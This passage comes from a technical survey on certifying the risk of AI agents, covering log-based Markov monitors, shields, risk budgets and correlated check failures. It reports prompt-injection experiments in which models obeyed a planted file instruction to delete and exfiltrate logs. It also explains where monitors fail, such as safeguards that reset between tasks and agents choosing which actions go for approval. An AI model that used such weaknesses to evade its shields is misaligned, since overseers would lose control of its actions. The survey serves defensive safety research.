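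Stopping must also be safe in itself. A records agent can simply shut down, but an aircraft's flight controller can't do so in mid-air.

### What each option costs

A guarantee with a fixed end date is usually the easiest to obtain, because it allows the hazard to stay above zero. If the records agent always stops work when its backup fails, its risk is 0.91% in the first year, but about 1.8% over two years. Anyone who renews the guarantee for a second year accepts more risk, even if nothing went wrong in the first. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* that keeping the risk low at each moment doesn't prevent this accumulation. Their method chooses actions by how they affect the probability of staying safe over a whole period.

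An invariant set removes the need to renew the guarantee, but it requires reliable limits on what can happen, and the agent may have to give up some useful actions. A safe stop requires much less knowledge of the system, but it ends the agent's work. A hazard that shrinks fast enough would let the agent run forever without an invariant set. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only systems that follow the same rules in every cycle. But the owner would need evidence that the hazard keeps shrinking. In the tenth year of the halving schedule described earlier, for example, the hazard would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is far too low to demonstrate by testing one agent.

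The invariant set is probably the best choice for the records agent, because only one kind of action can cause irreversible harm. The short deletion program described earlier can prevent that harm, and it limits the lifetime risk to 0.5% if it is 99.5% likely to have no relevant fault. Such a program is much harder to find for an agent that sends email, because whether a message does harm depends on its content and who reads it. That agent needs an end date or a safe stop unless its owner can reliably block harmful messages.

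## Certifying a language-model agent from its logs

The certificates in the last two sections need a model of how the system moves from state to state, and nobody starts with one for a language-model agent. The agent's owner has logs that record each tool call and what happened next. In 2025 and 2026, several groups published ways to turn these logs into a small Markov chain and calculate the chance of harm in that chain. In this section, a cycle is one executed tool call, such as reading a file or sending an email, and a task is a limited run of those calls.

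### Choosing the facts that define a state

The natural state of a language-model agent is its whole transcript, but long transcripts hardly ever repeat, so there are too few examples of any one to count what usually follows it. *Predicate abstraction* replaces the transcript with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For the records agent, the questions might be whether a working backup exists, whether a person has confirmed the deletion, and whether any records are gone for good. Transcripts with the same answers count as one abstract state, so three questions give at most eight states.

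*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied this to simulated household robots and self-driving cars. The first version of the paper, which called the system Pro2Guard, used the rule that a robot must not put a fork in a microwave that is on. Checking this rule requires two facts: whether the fork is in the microwave, and whether the microwave is on. Of the four combinations, only the one where both are true is unsafe. A fork in a microwave that is off is safe but one action away from harm, so a monitor can give a warning then.

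Leaving an important fact out of a chain's states can make its results badly misleading. For *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) collected 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment, fitted a chain to 285 of them and kept the rest for testing. They recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone, then condensed these into five risk levels. An agent at the "mild" level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the "critical" level. The mild level had the higher chance because its states came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. With a separate chain for each kind of task, higher levels carried higher risks. The mild level had an 85.1% chance of a violation in communication tasks, while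 no level had more than a 5% chance in system administration or debugging.

Those rates also depend on how the facts get their values. Dhodapkar and Pishori based their labels on which tool the agent used and which files it read, so an email with the private details removed got the same label as one that leaked them. Some of the recorded violations may therefore have been harmless.

### ProbGuard's learned chain

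Once every logged step has an abstract state, estimating the chain's transition probabilities is mostly counting. The latest version of the ProbGuard paper gives the example of a robot that puts water on to boil and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a package. In the logs, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or 16.85%.

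Plain counting gives a probability of zero to any possible transition that never appears in the logs. ProbGuard avoids this with *Laplace smoothing*, which adds a small constant to the count of every transition the engineer considers possible. The result is still an estimate, not an upper limit. Suppose a state has 184 logged departures and three possible next states, one of which never occurred. Adding 1 to each count gives the missing transition a probability of 0.53%, but the data are consistent, at 95% confidence, with anything up to 1.6%.

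While the robot works, the monitor looks up the robot's current abstract state and the estimated chance of staying safe from there. If that chance is below a set threshold, the monitor either stops the robot or warns the language model and prompts it to reconsider. The table gives the household results.

| Monitor | Runs that became unsafe | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
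| ProbGuard, stops the robot, strictest threshold | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| ProbGuard, stops the robot, loosest threshold | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| ProbGuard, asks the model to reconsider | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest threshold prevented nearly 94% of the unsafe runs, but also more than 80% of the completed tasks. Some of the lost completions were themselves unsafe, because a run can become unsafe on the way to its goal. Asking the model to reconsider was a much better compromise, preventing about 65% of unsafe runs and keeping about 80% of completions. In the paper's first version, AgentSpec, an older monitor with handwritten rules, cut unsafe runs to 19.79% without reducing completions.

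ProbGuard can in principle provide a statistical guarantee, but only with enough observations of every state. The first version gives an example with ten states, where estimates must be within 5 percentage points at 99% confidence. A state with 400 observed departures would need about 1,087 departures to meet that standard. The household chains had only 30 recorded runs per task, and certifying them would have taken at least 530. They are still useful for early warnings, but their probabilities are not certified limits.

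The chain is also specific to the agent and scenarios that produced the logs. In one driving scenario, it put the chance of eventually crashing at 47% for a nearly stationary car with nothing important ahead. Wang, Wei and colleagues had picked scenarios known to lead to violations, so that figure would be far too high for ordinary roads. A new language model would make different choices, so the agent's owner would need to collect new logs and refit the chain.

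### A certificate that covers any model

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, avoid the refitting by estimating only how the environment responds to each tool call. A filter called a shield blocks some calls in some states, and they assume that the agent makes the most dangerous remaining choice in every state. The certificate therefore covers every controller behind that shield, including language models built after the logs were made.

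It rests on four assumptions:

1. Once the abstract state and the tool call are known, the rest of the transcript gives no further information about the next abstract state. The agent may still use the whole transcript to choose its call.
2. Unsafe states are absorbing.
3. One action, HALT, is always available. It hands control to a person and ends the task safely.
4. The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever controller made it.

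The engineer also has to list every abstract state that each call could lead to. The bound is invalid if the list leaves one out, whereas including states the call can't lead to only makes the bound looser.

Baheri and Wei use the term *row* for each combination of state and call. For each row, the analyst counts the outcomes of the first n₀ uses. n₀ must be fixed before anyone looks at the logs, because an agent's behaviour depends on earlier outcomes. For example, if a call works half the time and an agent repeats it until it works, the success rate per log averages 69%, because every log ends with a success. Using exactly the first n₀ outcomes prevents this bias. If a row has fewer than n₀ uses, the analyst makes no estimate and allows any probability distribution over its listed outcomes.

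The estimated probabilities will differ somewhat from the true ones. Baheri and Wei measure the difference by adding up the absolute errors over all outcomes of a row. With confidence 1 − δ, this sum is at most β in every row at once, where

> β = √( (2/n₀) × ln( (2^k − 2) × R / δ ) )

Here k is the number of listed outcomes for the row and R is the number of rows with more than one outcome. The formula comes from a union bound. For each group of outcomes, the chance that the logs understate its probability by β/2 or more is at most e^(−n₀β²/2). Each of the R rows has 2^k − 2 groups to check, excluding the empty group and the full one. Summing the bounds over all groups and rows, setting the total to δ, and solving for β gives the radius. The observations need not be independent, because each error averages zero given everything that happened before it.

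Baheri and Wei's main grid test, described below, used n₀ = 672, R = 200 and δ = 0.05. These values give β = 0.18 for a row with four possible outcomes, so the true probabilities could differ from the estimates by a shift of up to 9 percentage points from some outcomes to others.

The last step is value iteration with a second worst case. Let U_k(s) be the upper limit on the chance of harm within k calls from state s. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT, and U₀ is 0 in all other safe states. For those states,

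> U_k(s) = max over permitted calls a, and over all rows q within β of the estimate, of Σ q(s′) × U_{k−1}(s′)

where q includes only listed outcomes. The worst q is easy to find: move up to β/2 of probability from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous one. Suppose a call leads, according to the logs, to a state with a 1% risk nine times in ten and to a state with a 20% risk otherwise. The estimated risk is 2.9%. With a β of 0.18, the probabilities become 81% and 19%, and the limit rises to 4.6%.

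For a task of at most T calls that starts in state s₀, the theorem is

> P_data [ for every controller behind the shield, P_run (harm within T calls) ≤ U_T(s₀) ] ≥ 1 − δ

The proof is by induction on the number of calls left. With no calls left, the limit equals the true risk. If the limit is at least the true risk with k − 1 calls left, the same is true with k calls left, because the maximum covers both the true row and the agent's choice of call. Under the assumptions, the argument fails only if some true row lies outside its confidence set, which happens with probability at most δ.

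This possible error doesn't depend on the shield, so the engineer can use the same logs to design the shield and to certify it. Baheri and Wei's program starts by permitting every call. It then forbids one call in one state at a time until U_T(s₀) is within the limit, preferring calls whose removal reduces the risk most and that a competent agent would use least. The program always finds a shield, because one that permits only HALT qualifies, but the result may be useless.

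The method is poor at proving that a possible disaster is very rare. If a call has three listed outcomes and one is irreversible harm, the worst case always adds β/2 to the chance of harm. Reducing β/2 to the records agent's limit of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ would take about 1.8 trillion observations of a single row at 95% confidence, whereas 2.6 million test cycles without harm would be enough to support the same limit. Certifying a very low risk therefore has to rely mainly on forbidding dangerous calls and knowing which outcomes are impossible.

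### How the certificate performed

Baheri and Wei first tried the method on a seven-by-seven grid, where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to cross between opposite corners in at most 16 moves without entering a block of nine unsafe cells in the middle. Each move had a 16% chance of slipping. Without a shield, the worst controller was almost certain to enter the block.

With 12,000 logged episodes and a risk limit of 10%, the program built a shield with a certified risk of 7.2%. The shield's exact worst-case risk was 0.9%, an eighth of the certified risk. In 40,000 simulated episodes, an adversary that always made the most dangerous permitted move entered the block 1.0% of the time. Recalculating the certificate for the same shield with 120,000 episodes reduced the certified risk to 2.3%.

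Using only part of the logged data made the shield more restrictive. It forbade 50.5% of the combinations of state and move, and using all of the data would have reduced this to 25.5%. Baheri and Wei also repeated the whole procedure on 100 fresh sets of logs, with both 2,500 and 12,000 episodes per set, and the true risk was below the certified risk every time. A hundred successes are consistent with the promised 95%, and show with 95% confidence that the procedure fails at most 3% of the time on this grid.

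The second test used a simulated file system. The agent's task was to change a file in a protected production directory after getting confirmation. It could cause harm by giving itself write access to that directory before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs, with a risk limit of 5%, and ran an adversary against each.

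| Method | Certified risk | Harm caused by the adversary | Combinations forbidden, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimates as exact ("plug-in") | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Certify only the agent in the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0 |
| Forbid anything seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 77 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4 |

The plug-in model assigned the dangerous sequences zero probability because they had never occurred in the logs. It certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and the adversary succeeded every time. Baheri and Wei's method assumes that a call with too few observations might lead to any of its listed outcomes, so the program forbids the call if one of those could lead to harm. The logs need to cover normal work but don't need to include disasters. The competent agent succeeded 99% of the time behind all five shields.

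The third test ran seven controllers behind a shield built from the scripted agent's logs. They were the scripted agent itself and three small open-weight Qwen2.5 language models, each model at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random its choices are. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the shield blocked a call, the model could try again, but a fourth blocked call in a row ended the task. The table covers five of the seven controllers.

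| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

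None of the 1,050 shielded episodes ended in harm. Without the shield, the largest model at temperature 0 obeyed the hidden instruction often enough to make 31 of its 39 attacked episodes unsafe. In the shielded runs, the shield blocked only the 39 deletions. The 3B model did far better with the shield. It tended to give itself write access too early, but after a refusal it went back and got the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model at temperature 0 opened every episode with a forbidden call, never succeeded and always stopped safely.

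These results are good evidence that one shield can serve several models. But each controller could reply only with the name of one of six tools. An agent that can write and run its own programs has far more ways to cause harm, and the engineer would have to describe all of them in the list of calls and outcomes.

### Testing the Markov assumption

Everything above depends on the first assumption, that the chosen facts capture all the relevant history. Baheri and Wei test it by checking whether the previous abstract state helps predict the next one when the present state and call are known. If it does, the present state is missing relevant history.

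The test found no such dependence in any of 160 rows on the grid or 15 rows in the file system. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact recording whether the agent has confirmation, the test rejected 4 of the 7 rows with enough data, so it can detect a serious omission.

A clean result is much weaker evidence, because the test covers only rows with plenty of data and would miss dependence on something that happened ten calls ago. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous call into account, the test found only two of the four bad rows, and on the grid it had too little data to check any row. The result can also depend heavily on the choice of test. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes 15 simulated sets of runs in which the next state depended on the last two states. A test based on how long runs take to reach an end state rejected the Markov assumption in none of them, while a test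 that compares how well different models fit rejected it in all 15.

Real agent logs can clearly violate the Markov assumption that the next risk level depends only on the present one. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, a chain that used only the present level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the two previous levels raised accuracy to 83.6%, and a statistical test rejected the assumption (p < 0.001). Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the simpler chain because it needs only one quick lookup per step, and they found that adding one previous level did not change how many violations their monitor detected. The simpler chain is a reasonable choice for a warning system, but a certificate is valid only if the assumption holds or the certificate allows for the error.

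Baheri and Wei provide such an allowance. Suppose that, for any two histories with the same abstract state, the probabilities of the next state differ by at most η in total. Adding η to the radius β makes the certificate valid again, and raises the certified risk by at most

> T × η / 2

For a task of ten calls with an η of 0.01, this adds at most 5 percentage points. For 8,760 hourly cycles, η would have to be below about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ to keep the addition under 1 percentage point.

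The logs can't show that η is so small. In the file-system test, the largest difference between histories was 0.08, well within what chance would produce. But if the true η were 0.08, the allowance for ten calls would be 40 percentage points. On the grid, the largest difference was 0.14, and a true η of that size would push the allowance for 16 moves above 100%. The engineer therefore has to justify a small η from knowledge of how the software works. An engineer who adds a missing fact after a failed test also needs fresh logs for the certificate, because the first set influenced the choice of facts.

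### When the facts themselves are uncertain

A program can reliably check whether a backup exists, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement, usually by another AI model that is sometimes wrong. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes the same distinction and uses "certified" only relative to fixed judgements of this kind or to explicit assumptions about probabilities.

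*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) bounds the risk when each such fact has only a probability. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing company secrets and another a 25% chance. A filter that blocks anything above 50% lets both through. But the chance that at least one contains secrets could be as high as 70%, so an agent that sends out a summary of both may well leak secrets.

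The exact probability of a violation depends on how the errors are related, which is usually unknown. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file and the tool misses a name the first time, it will probably miss it again, so multiplying the two failure rates would greatly understate the risk. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead look for the relationship between the errors that makes a violation most likely.

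In their main example, an agent redacts one file, adds a second file and sends the result to an outside supplier. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive and the second a 20% chance. The redaction has a 10% chance of failing. The method works in three steps:

1. Translate each command into a logical rule. The redacted file is sensitive if the original was sensitive and the redaction failed. The combined file is sensitive if either of its parts is.
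2. Consider every way of assigning probabilities to the combinations of true and false facts that agrees with the rules and the known percentages.
3. Find the assignment with the highest chance of a leak, and block the email if that chance is above the limit.

In the worst case, every redaction failure happens on a sensitive file, so the redacted file is still sensitive 10% of the time, and the two files are never sensitive at the same time. The chance of a leak is then 10% + 20% = 30%, compared with 27.2% if all the errors are independent. A firm that blocks any email with a leak risk of 30% or more would block this one only if it used the worst-case figure.

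The exact calculation needs a separate variable for each combination of facts, more than a billion for 30 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a simpler calculation, with variables only for the probability that each fact is true and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. Any real relationship between the errors satisfies the simplified constraints, so the simplified maximum can't be lower than the true one. It can be higher, in which case the filter may block something unnecessarily.

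The tests used 197 sequences of terminal commands and 377 runs of agents that use tools. At risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%, the simplified method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked did exceed it. A simulation that assumed independent errors caught only 60% to 70% of the risky actions in the terminal test. The new method took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, compared with 1 to 7 seconds for an earlier method that also allows for unknown correlations. On a third benchmark, about leaks in cryptographic software, the new method was slower than the earlier one.

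These scores measure agreement with the exact calculation. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier and redaction error rates at random and left out the more complicated runs, so the tests don't measure how many real leaks the filter would stop. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often, which is hard to guarantee if the attacker writes the text that the classifier reads.

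For a long-running agent, the worst-case bound soon becomes too pessimistic to be useful. If an agent merges 100 files and each has a 1% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that the result is sensitive is 100%. If the errors were independent, it would be 63%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe this drift towards 100% as the main limitation of their approach. Knowing how the errors are related can lower the bound, but the engineer needs evidence for that relationship.

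### From one task to many

Baheri and Wei's certificate covers one task, but an agent that runs for months does many. A longer run doesn't change δ, so the 5% chance that the logs are misleading applies only once, as long as the environment, the permissions, the abstract facts and the definition of harm stay the same. If one of these changes, the owner may need new logs and a new certificate, which would have its own chance of error.

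The risk from running the agent accumulates with every task. If each of 30 tasks has a certified risk of 0.072, as on the grid, the chance of harm in at least one of them could be as high as

> 1 − (1 − 0.072)³⁰ = 89%

Even at the exact worst-case risk of 0.9% per task, the total risk over 30 tasks would be 24%. To keep the total within the records owner's 1% limit, each task could carry a risk of at most about 0.034%. Collecting more logs would not bring the same shield within that limit, because its exact risk is 27 times too high. The engineer would have to forbid more moves or make slips less likely.

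Test results can also leave open a high risk over many episodes. Baheri and Wei observed no harm in 1,050 shielded episodes, so they can say with 95% confidence that the average risk was at most 0.29% per episode. At that rate, the chance of harm over 1,000 further episodes would be 94%, and the test alone can't rule this out. The certificate for the file-system shield gives a far lower risk, which rounds to 0.00. If the certified risk is exactly zero because no permitted sequence of calls can lead to harm, it stays zero over any number of tasks. But that conclusion depends on the engineer's list of possible outcomes, which 1,050 episodes without harm can support only weakly.

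As with the repeated jobs in the previous section, each new task must start in a state that the certificate covers. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out that safeguards for language-model agents usually reset at the start of each task, while the agent's memory and the effects of its actions carry over. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction in one task that takes effect in another, or split a harmful action into parts that each look harmless.

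In the file-system test, deleting a file outside the production directory and then sending data out counts as harm, and the shield relies on a stored fact that records the deletion. If that fact resets between tasks, the agent could delete the file in one task and send the data in the next without the shield detecting the harm. The owner has to keep such facts from one task to the next and certify the risk from every state in which a task might begin. Alternatively, the owner can treat the whole sequence as one long task. The starting states then need no separate check, but the allowance for missing history, T × η / 2, grows with every call.

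## Keeping the risk within its limit during operation

A certificate computed before launch holds only while the agent keeps to the permitted actions, repairs happen as fast as they do in the model, and nobody changes the agent or its surroundings. The owner has to maintain these conditions while the agent runs.

### How a shield is computed

Baheri and Wei's program found its *shield*, the filter that blocks some of an agent's actions, by forbidding calls until the certified risk was low enough. Most other shields come from a Markov decision process, in four steps:

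1. For each state, compute the lowest chance of harm that any policy can achieve from there.
2. For each action in that state, average these lowest chances over the possible next states. The result is the risk of taking the action now and being as careful as possible afterwards.
3. Permit the action if this risk is at or below a threshold.
4. During operation, look up each action the agent proposes, and replace a forbidden one with a permitted one.

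Step 1 needs upper limits, so Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use interval iteration.

Suppose the shield for the records agent looks one cycle ahead. In the normal state, every action has zero risk. When the backup is down, continuing to work has a 0.001 chance of losing records and stopping has a 0.0001 chance. A threshold of 0.0005 forces the agent to stop work. A threshold of 0.00001 leaves the agent with no permitted action.

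If the threshold is zero and the agent starts in a state from which harm is avoidable, the shield guarantees that the agent never causes harm. It also never interferes with an agent that is already perfectly safe. But it blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely, and for many agents that rules out nearly every action.

### Why a limit on each decision is not enough

A shield that permits a risk of 10⁻⁵ in every hourly cycle allows a risk of about 8.4% in a year. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove the general result. If every permitted action has a risk of at most λ, and the agent never gets stuck in a state with no permitted action, then

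> P(harm within n cycles) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

Computing the shield with a longer lookahead doesn't improve this bound, which can also be far too high. With λ = 0.0001, the shield makes the records agent stop work whenever the backup is down, and the formula gives a yearly bound of 58%. The Markov chain gives a yearly risk of 0.91%, because the agent spends 99% of its time in a state with no immediate risk. So a per-decision limit needs a separate calculation of the risk over the whole run.

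A "risk budget" can be a limit on the risk of each action rather than on the total risk over a long run. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that operate computer networks, defines an agent's risk budget as the highest permitted chance that a single change breaks the rules. With a budget of 0.1% per change, an agent that makes 1,000 changes could have a 63% chance of breaking the rules at least once.

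An example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why the shield may need a record of the agent's past choices. An agent passes three points. At each of the first two, it can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 10% chance of disaster. The third point carries a 10% chance of disaster whatever the agent does. Suppose the limit for the whole trip is 20%. One shortcut brings the total risk to 19%, within the limit, but two bring it to 27.1%. A shield that checks each decision separately against the 20% limit permits both shortcuts, because each time the risk from that point on is 19% if the agent takes no further shortcuts.

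Many published shields compare each action with the safest alternative instead of with a fixed threshold, which can leave the risk far above the limit. Heck and colleagues tested such a shield on a power-management problem with a 1% limit. The shield allowed every action, so the agent's risk was 47.9%, the same as without a shield.

They also prove that no perfect shield exists for limits strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless button and a disastrous one, and the limit is 50%. An agent that would press the disastrous button in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but an agent that would press it in both exceeds it. After heads, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done after tails. If it permits the disastrous button in both rooms, it fails to stop the agent that would press it in both. If it forbids the button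 in either room, it interferes with an agent that would press it only there and so meets the limit.

### Carrying the remaining risk forward

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve the problem by making the remaining risk allowance part of the state. The agent starts with an allowance equal to the limit for the whole run. Whenever it chooses an action, it must also assign an allowance to each possible next state, subject to two rules:

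- The average of the new allowances, weighted by the chance of each next state, can't exceed the present allowance.
- No state's allowance can be below the lowest risk achievable from that state. An unsafe state therefore needs an allowance of 1.

The allowance is then a supermartingale that starts at the limit and reaches 1 if the agent causes harm. By Ville's inequality, the chance of harm is at most the limit, however long the agent runs.

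On the three-point trip, the agent starts with a risk allowance of 0.20. The first shortcut uses 0.10 of it for possible disaster, which leaves at most 0.10/0.9, or about 0.11, for the second point. The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the agent takes the safe route first, it still has 0.20 at the second point and can take the shortcut there. In the coin example, the agent has to divide its allowance between the rooms before the toss.

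Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used this method to train agents in six simulated environments, with risk limits from 0.1% to 5%. The agents stayed within the limits both during and after training. The largest environment was a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. However, the method requires the transition probabilities of everything that affects safety.

Two later methods replace that knowledge with learned estimates. *ProSh* (2025) also tracks an allowance, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a neural network estimates future risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the chance that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. Training was considerably safer with this method than with a shield that checked single steps, but the network's estimate does not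 set an upper limit on the risk.

Heck and colleagues build shields from logs instead. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then add recorded decisions one at a time, keeping each addition only if the worst agent the shield would permit still meets the limit. In a drone-delivery task with a 20% limit, an agent that ignored safety had a risk of 24.0% without a shield. The strictest shield cut this to zero but permitted only 20.7% of the agent's choices. The shield built from logs permitted 65.6%, with a risk of 20.0%.

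An owner can keep extending such a shield between runs, but not during one. If the shield changes during a run, after the coin lands, it could permit pressing one disastrous button if the result is heads and the other if it is tails, because either addition alone meets the limit. Disaster would then be certain whichever way the coin lands.

### When the shield can't see the state

A shield that looks up the wrong state may permit a dangerous action. Scarbro and colleagues studied this with a simulated robot that represented an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimated the robot's position and heading from camera images, choosing among 15 states.

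The shield uses *conformal prediction*, which turns the network's single estimate of the state into a set of possible states. The size of the set depends on the network's errors on a separate collection of labelled images. If new images come from the same distribution, the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

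Larger sets made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck with no permitted action. Scarbro and colleagues leave a proof for the whole run to future work. Such a proof is difficult partly because the guarantee covers single images. With 99.5% coverage, an agent that checks its state every hour would get about 44 wrong sets a year on average. Another difficulty is that a shield changes where the agent goes, so the images it sees may no longer resemble the labelled ones.

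Delayed observations cause a similar problem, because the state may have changed by the time they arrive. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to handle these delays and tests them in driving simulators.

### A risk account

A *risk account* is a simpler way to limit the risk over the whole run. It starts at the lifetime limit ε, and each risky action reduces it by that action's chance of causing harm. If the next action's chance of causing harm is greater than the amount left, the agent has to stop or ask a person.

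Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proves that this works for agents that create other agents. Before action i, a controller outside the agents sets a charge a_i that is at least the chance of harm, given everything known so far. It approves the action only if all the charges so far, including this one, add up to at most ε. Then

> P(any harm) ≤ expected total of the charges ≤ ε

The first step is the union bound, so the actions need not be independent. The number of actions can also depend on what happens during operation.

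Suppose the owner gives the records agent a risk budget of 0.01. Each hour of work without a backup uses 0.001, so the budget covers ten such hours. At the usual rate of backup failures, it runs out after about 40 days. If the agent stops work during each failure, each hour without a backup uses 0.0001, and the budget lasts about 400 days. A small part of the budget must be kept in reserve, because the records remain at risk after the agent stops, until the backup recovers. If the agent stops work at once and shuts down after the recovery, the reserve has to be about 0.0001.

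The main weakness is that the charges can be too low. Wang gives an example in which half of the proposed actions are harmless and the other half have a risk of 2r, so a monitor that reports r for every action is right on average. But if an agent sends only the difficult cases for approval, and those are the dangerous half, every charge is half of what it should be. A charge has to reflect how the action was selected, and a monitor's score doesn't do this automatically.

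Work in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the specified harm is impossible, uses none of the allowed risk. An agent can therefore create many helpers there and use some of the allowed risk only when one of them gets authority to act outside. Without an account of the risk used, authority can spread dangerously. Suppose each agent with authority passes it on to an average of R others, and each independently causes harm with a small probability p. If R is below 1, the total risk is about p/(1 − R), which is ten times p at R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the number of agents may grow forever, and making each agent safer can't reduce the total risk below a certain level.

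Agents operating together need a shared limit on their total losses, in addition to individual limits. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The firm accepted at most $250,000 of unrecoverable losses a day. A sudden rise in prices gave every agent a reason to buy at once. With only individual limits, losses exceeded the firm's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With 1,000 agents, they averaged 48 times the limit.

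A shared account kept losses within the limit in every run, and they averaged about half the limit. The account charged each purchase 52% of its price, the 95th percentile of the loss, although the average loss was only 25% of the price. Because of this caution, only 14% of the orders in the burst went through. An alarm that stopped the fleet once losses reached the limit was less effective because the purchases had already been made. When losses were seen 50 time steps late, they reached 2.2 times the limit.

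Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* also recommends checks before, during and after an action, and lists deletions, payments and sent messages as irreversible. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's account can still fail if the charges are wrong or if one event causes losses on many purchases at once. They consider pricing such shared losses the main unsolved problem.

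The unit of the risk budget matters too. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model agent one budget for all the steps of a task. The system samples several possible results of each step, scores how dangerous they are and gives the worst scores the most weight. It allows the step if the weighted score fits within the remaining budget. This reduced the success rate of one set of direct attacks on an agent based on Llama 3 70B from 87.75% to 43.5%. But the budget is measured in points on a danger scale, so staying within it doesn't limit the probability of harm.

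### Recovery and restarts

Slow repairs can use up a risk limit, just as reckless actions can. In the three-state chain, the records agent has a 95% chance of recovering its backup in each hour of an outage. Cutting this to 10%, with the frequency of outages and the hourly chance of losing records unchanged, raises the yearly risk from about 8.7% to about 55%, because outages last about ten hours on average instead of one. Even an agent that always stops work during an outage would have a yearly risk of about 7.6%, compared with 0.91% when recovery is fast. If a guarantee assumes fast recovery, someone therefore needs to measure recovery times and respond when they get longer.

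Recovery can also mean steering back to a state that a certificate covers. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated racing drone. A learned controller flies the drone in states that have passed a statistical test. In other states, a second controller steers it toward the nearest region that has passed. Safe overtaking was more likely with this combination than with the methods it was compared against. Bounding the risk of a whole flight would also require knowing how often the second controller gets the drone back safely.

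A scheduled restart helps only if the hazard rises during a run. Take the earlier example of an agent with a 0.1% risk in its first month, and suppose that each monthly restart makes it as good as new:

| Hazard during a run | Yearly risk without restarts | With monthly restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Rising (κ = 1.5) | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Falling (κ = 0.6) | 0.44% | 1.2% |

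If most failures happen soon after launch, restarting nearly triples the risk.

Clearing a language model's context can also reduce its errors, as Sinha et al. and Zhao found in the arithmetic experiments described earlier. But in real work, the context may contain a safety instruction that still applies, such as the backup rule in Shen et al.'s scenarios. The owner has to store such instructions elsewhere before clearing the context.

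The system also has to keep the remaining risk allowance across restarts. If the agent on the three-point trip restarts after its first shortcut and gets a fresh allowance of 0.20, the shield will permit the second shortcut.

### Checks that fail together

A second check on each action reduces risk much less when the same cause can defeat both checks. If two checks each miss 1% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.01%. Now suppose a tenth of each check's misses come from a cause that defeats both. That cause alone lets through 0.1% of dangerous actions, and separate misses that happen to coincide add about 0.008%. Together the checks miss about 0.11%, eleven times as many as if their misses were independent. A third check with the same weakness hardly helps, because the shared cause still lets through 0.1%.

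Measurements on language models suggest that shared causes are common:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors.
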